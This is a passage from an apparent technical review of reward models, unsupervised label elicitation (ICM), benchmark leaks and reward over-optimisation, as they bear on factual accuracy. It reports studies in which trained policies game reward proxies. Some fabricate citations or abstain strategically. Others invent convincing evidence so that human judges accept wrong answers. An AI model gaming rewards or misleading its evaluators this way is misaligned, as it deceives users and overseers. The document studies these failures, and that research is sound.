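where α sets the weight of predictability. They start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

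1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and resolve any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims involved and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, accept it anyway with probability exp(−d/T).
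5. Lower T, called the temperature, and return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor start. The temperature starts at 10, where the search has a 61 percent chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5. After 1,000 steps, the temperature is about 1.3 and the chance is about 2 percent. The search typically takes two to four steps per claim.

### Four statements about harmlessness

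Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means making a program pass its automatic checks without doing its job. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can 3 and 4. The table shows four of the sixteen possible labellings, with α at 50. The probabilities are illustrative, and for simplicity all four labels within a labelling have the same probability. The formula counts every contradiction twice, once for each statement involved.

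| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the others | αP | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Wen and colleagues want the first labelling, which scores best of the three that contain no contradictions. The third scores badly because it marks both honesty and hacking the tests as good, so its labels don't follow one recognisable rule.

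The second labelling reverses every label in the first. CCS would give both the same loss, but ICM can distinguish them because a pretrained model already associates the word "harmless" with honesty. The same knowledge helps the search recover from a bad start. On TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong.

Labelling everything true is highly predictable, and in this example it gets the best score despite its contradictions. A single contradiction lowers the score very little when α is 50, so step 3 has to remove contradictions directly. Without the consistency rules, the search almost always ended in this kind of uniform labelling on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, but rarely on TruthfulQA.

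ICM therefore relies on the pretrained model's concept of "true" or "harmless". If that concept includes a popular misconception, ICM can select labels that match it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with coherence optimisation in general.

### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on TruthfulQA answers, solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems, and Alpaca response pairs. They used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two datasets. The table compares the test accuracy of models fine-tuned on different labels with that of a CCS probe.

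| Method | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K solutions (%) | Alpaca (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Fine-tuning on human labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| CCS probe | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 |

On the two factual tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on true labels. Alpaca's labels are opinions rather than facts about which response is more helpful and harmless. Each training label came from one person, while each test label is the majority opinion of four. ICM's lead on Alpaca means that its labels produced a model closer to the majority view than individual raters' labels did.

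Wen and colleagues also flipped some of the true labels at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. Models learned less from these labels than from ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding better. If so, ICM's mistakes may also fit that understanding, and training on them could reinforce those mistakes.

To show where the method fails, the team built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because a pretrained model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. The method can find a concept only if it is salient to the model. The poem test doesn't show whether ICM would still label by truth if another concept were more salient.

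### A reward model without human labels

The original ICM requires every labelled example to fit in one prompt, which is impractical for long chatbot responses. For a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues divided the examples into groups, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all but one group, used that copy to relabel the remaining group, and repeated this for each group.

They applied this version to 5,000 pairs of responses, using pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label whether one response was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. They fine-tuned the same model on these labels to make a reward model, and trained a second reward model on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses in production. They then used each reward model to train a separate Claude 4 Sonnet assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

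The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat. The team's blog post, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, describes a similar assistant, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, that beat its human-supervised counterpart.

A third reward model, the one Anthropic uses in production for Claude 4 Opus, scored the Sonnet assistants about equally. Those scores don't establish that the assistants made equally few false claims. Honesty was also only one of three qualities in the labels, so a helpful response with a factual error could have won its comparison. If all the reward models gave higher scores to confident or detailed answers, both assistants could have improved their scores without becoming more accurate.

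Wen and colleagues' tests of the reward models themselves are more informative, because they compare each model's choices with known preferences. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark described in the first section, the Sonnet reward model without human labels chose correctly about 79 percent of the time. The one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. On two difficult test sets, one of them in mathematics, it scored 66 percent, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. The assistant trained with the weaker reward model, the one without human labels, still scored as high as the other assistant, which is another reason not to treat an assistant's score as a measure of correctness.

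### Leaks and surface cues in TruthfulQA

The evidence that ICM finds truth depends heavily on its TruthfulQA score. The paper gives the consistency rule for this test as "two different answers cannot both be true". That rule works for mathematics, where two different numbers can't both be the solution, but TruthfulQA lists several true answers to many of its questions. For example, "Los Angeles" and "San Francisco and Los Angeles" are both true answers to the question of which cities get less rain than Boston.

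In practice, the experiment used a different rule. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their true labels matched and opposite labels if they differed. A question with six answers has 64 possible labellings, but this rule allows only two. If the model recognises one answer as obviously false, the rule gives it the correct labels for the other five.

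The rule can help even when the model recognises none of the answers. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and four of the answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The grouping requires these four to be all true or all false. Only one city can be the biggest, so the model can infer without any knowledge of geography that all four are false.

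Wen and colleagues worried that their results looked too good, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without the labels. That would not have removed the leak if the copy kept the groups. But the leak can't explain all of their results, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when they dropped the consistency rule.

A model can also guess some of TruthfulQA's answers from their wording. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) shows that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One trick is to avoid options that paraphrase each other, since only one option can be correct. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's designers acknowledged this weakness and introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, though their earlier tests had suggested that models weren't exploiting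 the weakness much.

The new version also has surface cues. *Judging by the cover* reports that a classifier can pick the true answer 68.9 percent of the time, again without seeing the question, from features such as the answer's length, negations and hedging. These figures show that a labelling based on caution or negation would be coherent and look fairly accurate on this benchmark. On other questions, the same labelling could reward hedged falsehoods over plainly stated facts. The figures don't show how much of ICM's 90.9 percent came from wording, because Wen and colleagues' task differs from both versions by labelling one answer at a time.

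### Simpler methods that do about as well

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested which parts of ICM matter. Their simplest baseline, a prompt with a few randomly labelled example claims, closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between the untrained model's accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within one point of accuracy with true labels. Examples evidently help by showing the model what the task is, even when the labels are random.

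The next method, bootstrapping, starts with the model's unaided labels. It puts some of these in a prompt as examples, has the model label more claims, and uses the new labels as the next set of examples. With a consistency rule added, bootstrapping closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap through prompting and 91 to 99 percent through fine-tuning. It also takes much less computation than ICM, which recomputes the probability of every existing label at each step.

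This fits Qiu and colleagues' theory, in which bootstrapping approximately samples answers according to their coherence. But the success of random labels suggests another explanation, that these benchmarks are easy. A method can do well on them by getting the model to use a concept it already has, with little need to search carefully over labels.

The results also depended on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained around 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent. They suggest that large amounts of correct data give a model new knowledge, while its own labels can only bring out knowledge it already has. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale.

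### When another feature is more salient than truth

In February 2026, an overlapping team, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, published *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared CCS, PCA, bootstrapped prompting and several other methods on less convenient data. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because it needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. Some of the methods also used easy labelled statements that one number is larger than another, in the hope that a probe trained on them would work on harder claims.

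For the first test, Canavan and colleagues took pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer. In another, the solution had extra punctuation, and in a third, it was in the past or future tense instead of the present. The professor's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. The extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and the change of tense by at most 2. They suggest that agreement is the most salient of the three features to the model.

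Political claims contain such features naturally. LIAR is a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled in this experiment for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether each statement was left-wing, the labels each method produced followed political leaning. When it asked whether each statement was factually correct, the labels still followed political leaning more closely than correctness for every method except ensembles of PCA probes. A reward model trained on such labels would reward one side's claims whether or not they were true.

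Wen and colleagues argued that mutual predictability overcomes Farquhar and colleagues' objection to CCS. The LIAR result is evidence against this, because bootstrapped prompting also uses earlier labels to predict later ones, and it too followed political leaning. The evidence isn't conclusive, since ICM optimises predictability directly and might have behaved differently. In a similar test on news comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but toxicity was the more salient feature. Bootstrapped prompting was the only method that didn't clearly favour toxicity.

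### Unbalanced data and questions of value

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of true and false claims, but a good policy's answers are mostly true, so Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the mathematics data. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every training solution was correct. In that case, a text is right exactly when it ends by calling the solution true. Subtracting the average activation for each ending, as CCS does, should then remove the information about truth along with the information about the words.

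The same reasoning applies when every training solution is wrong, yet CCS and PCA did as well as before or better, which the researchers call surprising. More methods had trouble on a set of computer commands, where the task was to rank malicious sequences below safe ones. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on easy labelled data scored above 0.75 (chance is 0.5). It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model and 0.67 with the smaller one.

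The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions, such as views on gun rights, that have no factual answer. A good scorer would be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from within the mathematics. The share would be 50 percent if a method scored both kinds of claim the same way and close to 100 percent if it gave every opinion the same middling score. It was below 60 percent for every method, including some that ranked the mathematics well. Their March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

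*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies coherent labelling to questions of value. It uses ICM to label moral judgements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". At least 81 percent of the labels matched those in Norm Bank, a record of crowdsourced opinions. Manners have no separate answer key, so this figure measures agreement with the people who gave those opinions. A reward model trained on a mixture of such claims and factual ones would score a common opinion and a fact on the same scale.

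Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would pick up truth even if the most salient feature was something else. The other combined unsupervised training with the easy labelled data, so that true labels could keep the probe from learning irrelevant features. Both sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three challenges. The PCA ensembles, for example, resisted political leaning on LIAR but failed on the news comments.

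Some of the data in these tests are artificial, and a few methods just learned to tell mathematics from politics. The tests also left out methods that fine-tune the model, which is how Wen and colleagues built their reward model. Still, real data are much more likely to contain a professor's opinion or a political slant than "Banana" or "Shed".

### Silent failure

In all these experiments, the researchers found the failures by comparing the labels with an answer key. Developers who use coherent labelling because they have no answer key can't make this comparison. A failure is silent if it doesn't show up in anything these developers can measure.

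Suppose a reward model has learned to label claims by political leaning. On a test set where leaning matches truth for 90 percent of the claims, it will be 90 percent accurate. If the match falls to 50 percent on the claims it scores in use, its accuracy will also fall to 50 percent. Its labels can remain just as predictable from one another and free of contradictions, so its coherence score would not reveal the drop. A policy trained on its rewards would also appear to improve, since its scores would keep rising.

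Shrivastava and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they tried to reproduce ICM with its published code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but they could find the peak only because they had human labels, which ICM is supposed to work without.

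## What selection does to a proxy that correlates with truth

A reward model can track truth well on ordinary text and still be a bad guide to it once developers use its scores to pick answers or to train a policy. Developers usually measure the model's accuracy on answers that weren't chosen for their scores, but the answers that come out of selection or training are no longer a random sample of text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways in which this weakens the link between score and truth. Three matter here: selection favours answers that the model overrates by chance, training moves the policy into kinds of text where the score never tracked truth, and the policy produces a rewarded feature without its usual cause.

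### Lucky errors

Suppose every answer has a degree of truth, such as the share of its claims that are true, and a score from the reward model. Measure both in standard deviations from the policy's average, and assume they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. Best-of-n sampling with 16 answers picks the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. An answer's expected truth is 0.6 times its score, so the chosen answer is on average only 1.06 standard deviations above the mean in truth.

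| Answers to choose from | Gain on the score | Gain on truth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

The difference comes from lucky errors in the score. If the score is truth plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.6 between score and truth means that truth accounts for 36 percent of the score's variance and error for 64 percent. The score gained by selection splits the same way on average, because an answer with a lucky error is as likely to be picked as an equally high-scoring answer without one. About one time in nine, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is less true than the policy's average answer.

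Truth still rises with every extra answer in this model, so a developer's only possible mistake is to overestimate the gain. Gao and colleagues point out that if lucky errors of this kind were the only problem, the true reward would never fall as the score rose, but it did fall in their experiments.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculation assumes that extreme errors are very rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of the values beyond 4 standard deviations are also beyond 5, as the Alignment Forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often. If an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for example, about half of the errors beyond 4 are also beyond 5.

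Suppose the errors follow this heavy-tailed distribution while truth stays normally distributed, and the system keeps only answers that score above 100. An answer has essentially no chance of being 100 standard deviations truer than average, but one answer in a million has an error that large. Nearly every selected answer therefore passes the threshold because of its error, and the selected answers are on average only about 0.03 standard deviations truer than the average answer. With a threshold of 10, they would be about 0.3 standard deviations truer, so the stricter threshold selects answers that are less true on average.

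Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gain in truth goes to zero if the error is independent of truth and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is light enough and truth has no upper limit, the gain grows without limit. (The share of true claims does have an upper limit, so for factuality the second result means only that selection keeps helping.)

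The usual KL penalty does not solve the problem. Suppose rewards follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, so that an answer with a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion. A policy that writes such answers once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 1.5 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, because the policy has changed so few of its answers. Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* instead uses the chi-squared divergence, which would be about 1,000 for this change, and proves that limiting it limits the damage.

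"Catastrophic" here means that the policy ends up no truer than it started. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this kind of failure the law's weak form. In the strong form, optimising the measure does harm. It can do harm on average only if the proxy's error is related to the truth. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy has its largest errors on the worst outcomes, so maximising the proxy minimises the goal.

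Such a connection can also undo the reassuring result for light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, truth is standard normal. Answers within one standard deviation of average get normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers get no error. The scorer is unbiased and scores the best answers exactly, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues put the eventual gain in truth at zero. By my arithmetic it should be 1, because the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to reach a high score. With either figure, the gain stops growing as selection gets stronger.

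Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also searched for text sequences with extreme rewards, but using the highest-reward sequence in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. Since light-tailed independent errors should not make the true reward fall, they suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues observed comes from errors that depend on the quality of the answer.

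### Leaving the range where the correlation held

Such dependence can arise when the reward model's training data contain few examples of the answers it will later favour. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher no matter how long they get, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than any that raters saw.

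*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The reward is 0.6 times an output's quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

| Output | How often the policy writes it | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In ordinary output the reward correlates strongly with quality (0.88), but the worst output has the highest reward. As the number of candidates grows, the average reward keeps rising, while average quality rises only at first. Quality goes from 0.74 without selection to 0.84 with the best of 4, because selection mostly replaces B with A. It then falls to 0.76 with the best of 16 and 0.47 with the best of 100, because C turns up more often among the candidates.

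A correlation measured on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how well the scorer tracks truth among the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) also concludes from theory that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among those answers. Ranking bad answers in the wrong order does little damage, since selection discards them anyway.

### Features without their usual cause

A policy can also break the link between a proxy and truth with answers that look ordinary. Suppose half of all writers look up a date before they give it. They are right 90 percent of the time and cite a source 80 percent of the time. The others are right 50 percent of the time and cite a source 10 percent of the time. Then 86 percent of cited answers are true, compared with 57 percent of uncited ones, so it makes sense for a reward model trained on this text to score cited answers higher.

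A policy that can't look anything up can still add a citation to every answer. It gets the full reward for citing, and 50 percent of its answers are true, as before. The writers' citations and accuracy both came from looking things up, but the policy reproduces only the citations. More data from the same writers would not help, because the correlation in their text is real.

Gao and colleagues also list the possibility that the policy actively manipulates the scorer. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

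### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the combined effect. To avoid paying for human labels, they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

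Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β the later decline. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n reward peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and returns to zero at d = 5. The best-of-n formula, chosen using up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance.

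*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an imperfect proxy can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, as well as the rise and fall. A proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

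Newer work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an approximate upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

σ is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A small K stops the policy from being selective, and a small M leaves it knowing too little about which answers to select. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit.

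They tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, by varying it from 600 to 300,000 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of log M fitted the best achievable gain very well, though log M fitted almost equally well in some settings. Over that 500-fold increase in data, the square root of log M grows by only 40 percent. The theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed. The gold standard is itself a reward model, so the tests don't measure factuality directly.

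Experiments with separate measures of quality show similar divergences:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training proxy kept rising to 72 percent.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward favoured well-grounded behaviour. Its grounding measure reached about 88 percent, but the share of its answers that exactly matched the answer key fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.
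- In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words, while its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The paper describes the hack as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may be refusals to commit and not false answers.

Between steps 15 and 45, the legal model's accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent on a small test of 84 questions, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. A limit on KL divergence would have had to be extremely tight to prevent this drop.

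Better reward models help less than their test scores suggest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models which reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation data, but often lose that advantage when developers train a policy against them. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

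### More convincing but no more correct

Like these experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens to answers, but it also measured what happens to the people who judge them. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A policy based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against a reward model built for this task and, separately, against a general one built from public votes on chatbot answers. In a programming task, a different policy earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

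They then hired 35 people to judge the QuALITY answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The first group had three minutes and the passage for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Training | Change in answers people accepted (points) | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after (%) |
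|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained QuALITY policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for false answers, whereas the original policy sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the policies became more correct and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

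Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard training, but researchers who later reran the code for the general QuALITY setup disputed that. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy, which usually removed the information needed to answer. Neither QuALITY reward model received the story. The policy learned to give the same letter about 98 percent of the time and argue for it. When the researchers switched to a model that could read the whole story, prompted it to reason first, and gave the story to the reward model as well, accuracy rose along with the reward.

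The original team replied that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they had withheld the story to simulate judges who lack time to check long documents. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the policies in the other two setups. They did find that the code for the programming setup also cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions.

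The human results still show that these policies became better at convincing people that wrong answers were correct. They are weak evidence about training in which the policy and reward model can both read the source. However, the disputed setup is close to normal for a text-only reward model, which has only the question, the answer and the argument. The experiment can't show that a policy would learn to persuade rather than to answer correctly when it could learn either. In a further test, the critics reintroduced the missing-information problem but kept the newer model and the reasoning prompt. Accuracy was much lower than with the full story, but it did not fall as the reward rose.

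### A model of persistent hallucination

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that a policy can settle on false answers even when the reward favours true ones. In their model, a policy chooses between a fluent falsehood and a less fluent truth. The reward model approves the falsehood with probability p_F and the truth with probability p_T. The policy wrongly believes that these two probabilities must add up to 1. It believes that falsehoods win approval with probability θ and truths with probability 1 − θ, and it estimates θ from its own experience. If it writes falsehoods a fraction π of the time, its estimate is

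θ = π p_F + (1 − π)(1 − p_T)

It prefers falsehoods whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose truths win approval with probability p_T = 0.8 and falsehoods with probability p_F = 0.6. A policy that always tells the truth estimates θ at 0.2 and keeps telling the truth. A policy that always writes falsehoods estimates θ at 0.6, which implies that truth would win approval only 40 percent of the time, so it keeps writing falsehoods. If p_T is 0.4 and p_F is 0.2, either habit wins approval less than half the time and makes the other look better, so the policy switches back and forth. Truth is the only lasting outcome when p_T is above 0.5 and p_F is below 0.5.

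The conclusion depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that the probabilities add up to 1, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require. An algorithm that compares several answers to the same question will favour the truth scored at 0.8 over the falsehood scored at 0.6, provided the policy writes both often enough. The 0.5 threshold also has no counterpart in a Bradley-Terry reward model, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preferences it predicts. A policy that never writes the true answer can still get stuck, whatever it believes, because the algorithm has no true answer to compare with the others.

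Xu and colleagues tested the model on six language model families and found roughly the predicted pattern, including the switching. They showed the language models simulated rewards for their last ten choices, using prompts about whether to agree with a mistaken user, but did not train them. A language model that simply repeated a choice that was just rewarded and changed one that wasn't would also switch often when both rewards are low and make long runs of one choice when both are high. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that training on a reward model creates this trap.

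### What each proxy costs to imitate

A simpler explanation for false answers is that some proxies are easier to imitate than to satisfy. The question about *Cry Pretty* has only one correct answer, October 23, but a policy that hasn't learned that date can still earn several of the rewards described so far.

| What the scorer rewards | What a true answer requires | What a false answer requires |
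|---|---|---|
| A citation that nobody checks | The date and a citation | A citation |
| One date throughout the answer | The date, repeated | Any date, repeated |
| The same date in every sample | The date, every time | Any date, every time |
| Support from a page the policy chooses | A page with the right date | A page with the wrong date |
| Agreement with the RIAA's own entry | The date in the entry | No false date will do |

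Under the first three proxies, a false answer is penalized no more than a true one and saves the work of finding the date. A policy can therefore learn to attach fabricated citations to guesses, or to converge on one answer under majority voting. Support is harder to fake, but only if the scorer picks a reliable document. Even then, a policy that can't earn the reward for the date may earn some for filler claims.

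The damage also depends on what the policy has already learned. Under the earlier toy scorer, a policy that has learned the date gets the highest reward by giving it with a citation, so it has an incentive to tell the truth. A policy that hasn't learned the date can still get most of the reward by guessing and citing a source. If the scorer hasn't learned the date either, training doesn't reward either policy for finding it out.

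## How the gap between proxy and truth is measured

A reward model that follows truth and one that follows citations will usually choose the same answer, because true answers have citations more often than false ones. To tell the two models apart, researchers need conflict pairs, in which one answer is true and the other is false but scores better on the proxy. They measure the gap by how often the reward model picks the true answer in these pairs.

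### Conflict pairs

Suppose truth and the proxy favour the same answer in 80 percent of the pairs in a test set. A scorer that gets all of those right, but only a quarter of the conflict pairs, has an overall accuracy of

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

A second scorer ignores the proxy and correctly judges 85 percent of the pairs of each kind. The two scorers start with the same overall accuracy. But if a policy learns to add the rewarded feature to false answers until 60 percent of the pairs are conflict pairs, the first scorer's accuracy falls to 55 percent while the second's stays at 85 percent.

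RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, reports something close to this measure for writing style. In its easy pairs the right answer has the more polished style, in its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer is the more polished one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the accuracy of many reward models on each kind, including these four:

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
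|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first three are within 3 points of each other on the easy pairs and 28 points apart on the hard ones. When style and correctness conflict, the first prefers the better-styled answer to the correct one more than half the time. The last, trained on 40 million preference pairs, hardly has this problem. But the hard pairs test only for a bias toward style, and they include code and safety as well as facts. A model that does well on them could still prefer a false answer with a citation to a true answer without one.

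### Crossing truth with the proxy

The four answers about *Cry Pretty* in the first section form a factorial design, since each is either true or false and either cited or uncited. The truth effect is the average score difference between the true and false versions, and the citation effect is the average difference between the cited and uncited ones. For the toy scorer, the truth effect is 0.4 and the citation effect is 1.4. When the two effects add up, as they do here, the scorer gets the conflict pair wrong if the citation effect is larger than the truth effect.

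The design can also detect when the effect of one factor depends on the other. A scorer might distinguish true dates from false ones only when neither has a citation, and an average over all four answers would hide that. AuthorityBench crossed truth with citations in this way, but it measured models' answers rather than reward scores.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied the design to five reward models, varying both correctness and hedging. They began each answer either with "The answer is" or with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In their view, a reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank a direct true answer first, then a hedged true one, a hedged false one and a direct false one. All five models scored the direct false answer above the hedged false one. Hedging the true answer lowered accuracy by an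 average of 22.6 percent, because the models sometimes scored a confident false answer above a hedged true one.

Because the researchers choose the combinations themselves, the proxy can't stand in for truth in their data. The result still depends on how they make the false answers. While building RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with models' unprompted errors than with errors inserted on instruction. A design that uses inserted errors will therefore tend to overstate the effect of truth. A scorer's response to a single sentence with October changed to November may also be a poor guide to how it treats a long answer with one mistake in the middle.

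### Editing one feature

A simpler test is to change one feature of an existing answer and record how the score changes. This is easy to run because nobody needs to know whether the answer is true. Hou and colleagues ran this kind of test by editing reference lists.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems many times, kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and had the same model make the correct one more verbose. This raised the average length of the correct solutions from 171 words to 477, while the incorrect ones averaged 184. A reward model that scores only correctness should pick the correct solution equally often in both versions. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small network, picked the short correct solutions at chance but usually picked the long ones. Several newer models more often picked a concise wrong solution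 over a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Editing a response to test one feature usually changes others too. A rewrite that nearly triples the length of a solution may make the final answer harder to find or introduce a mistake, and a reward model that penalised the mistake would appear to penalise length. Similarly, deleting the question from a reward model's input, as in the tests described earlier, also prevents the model from checking the response against the question.

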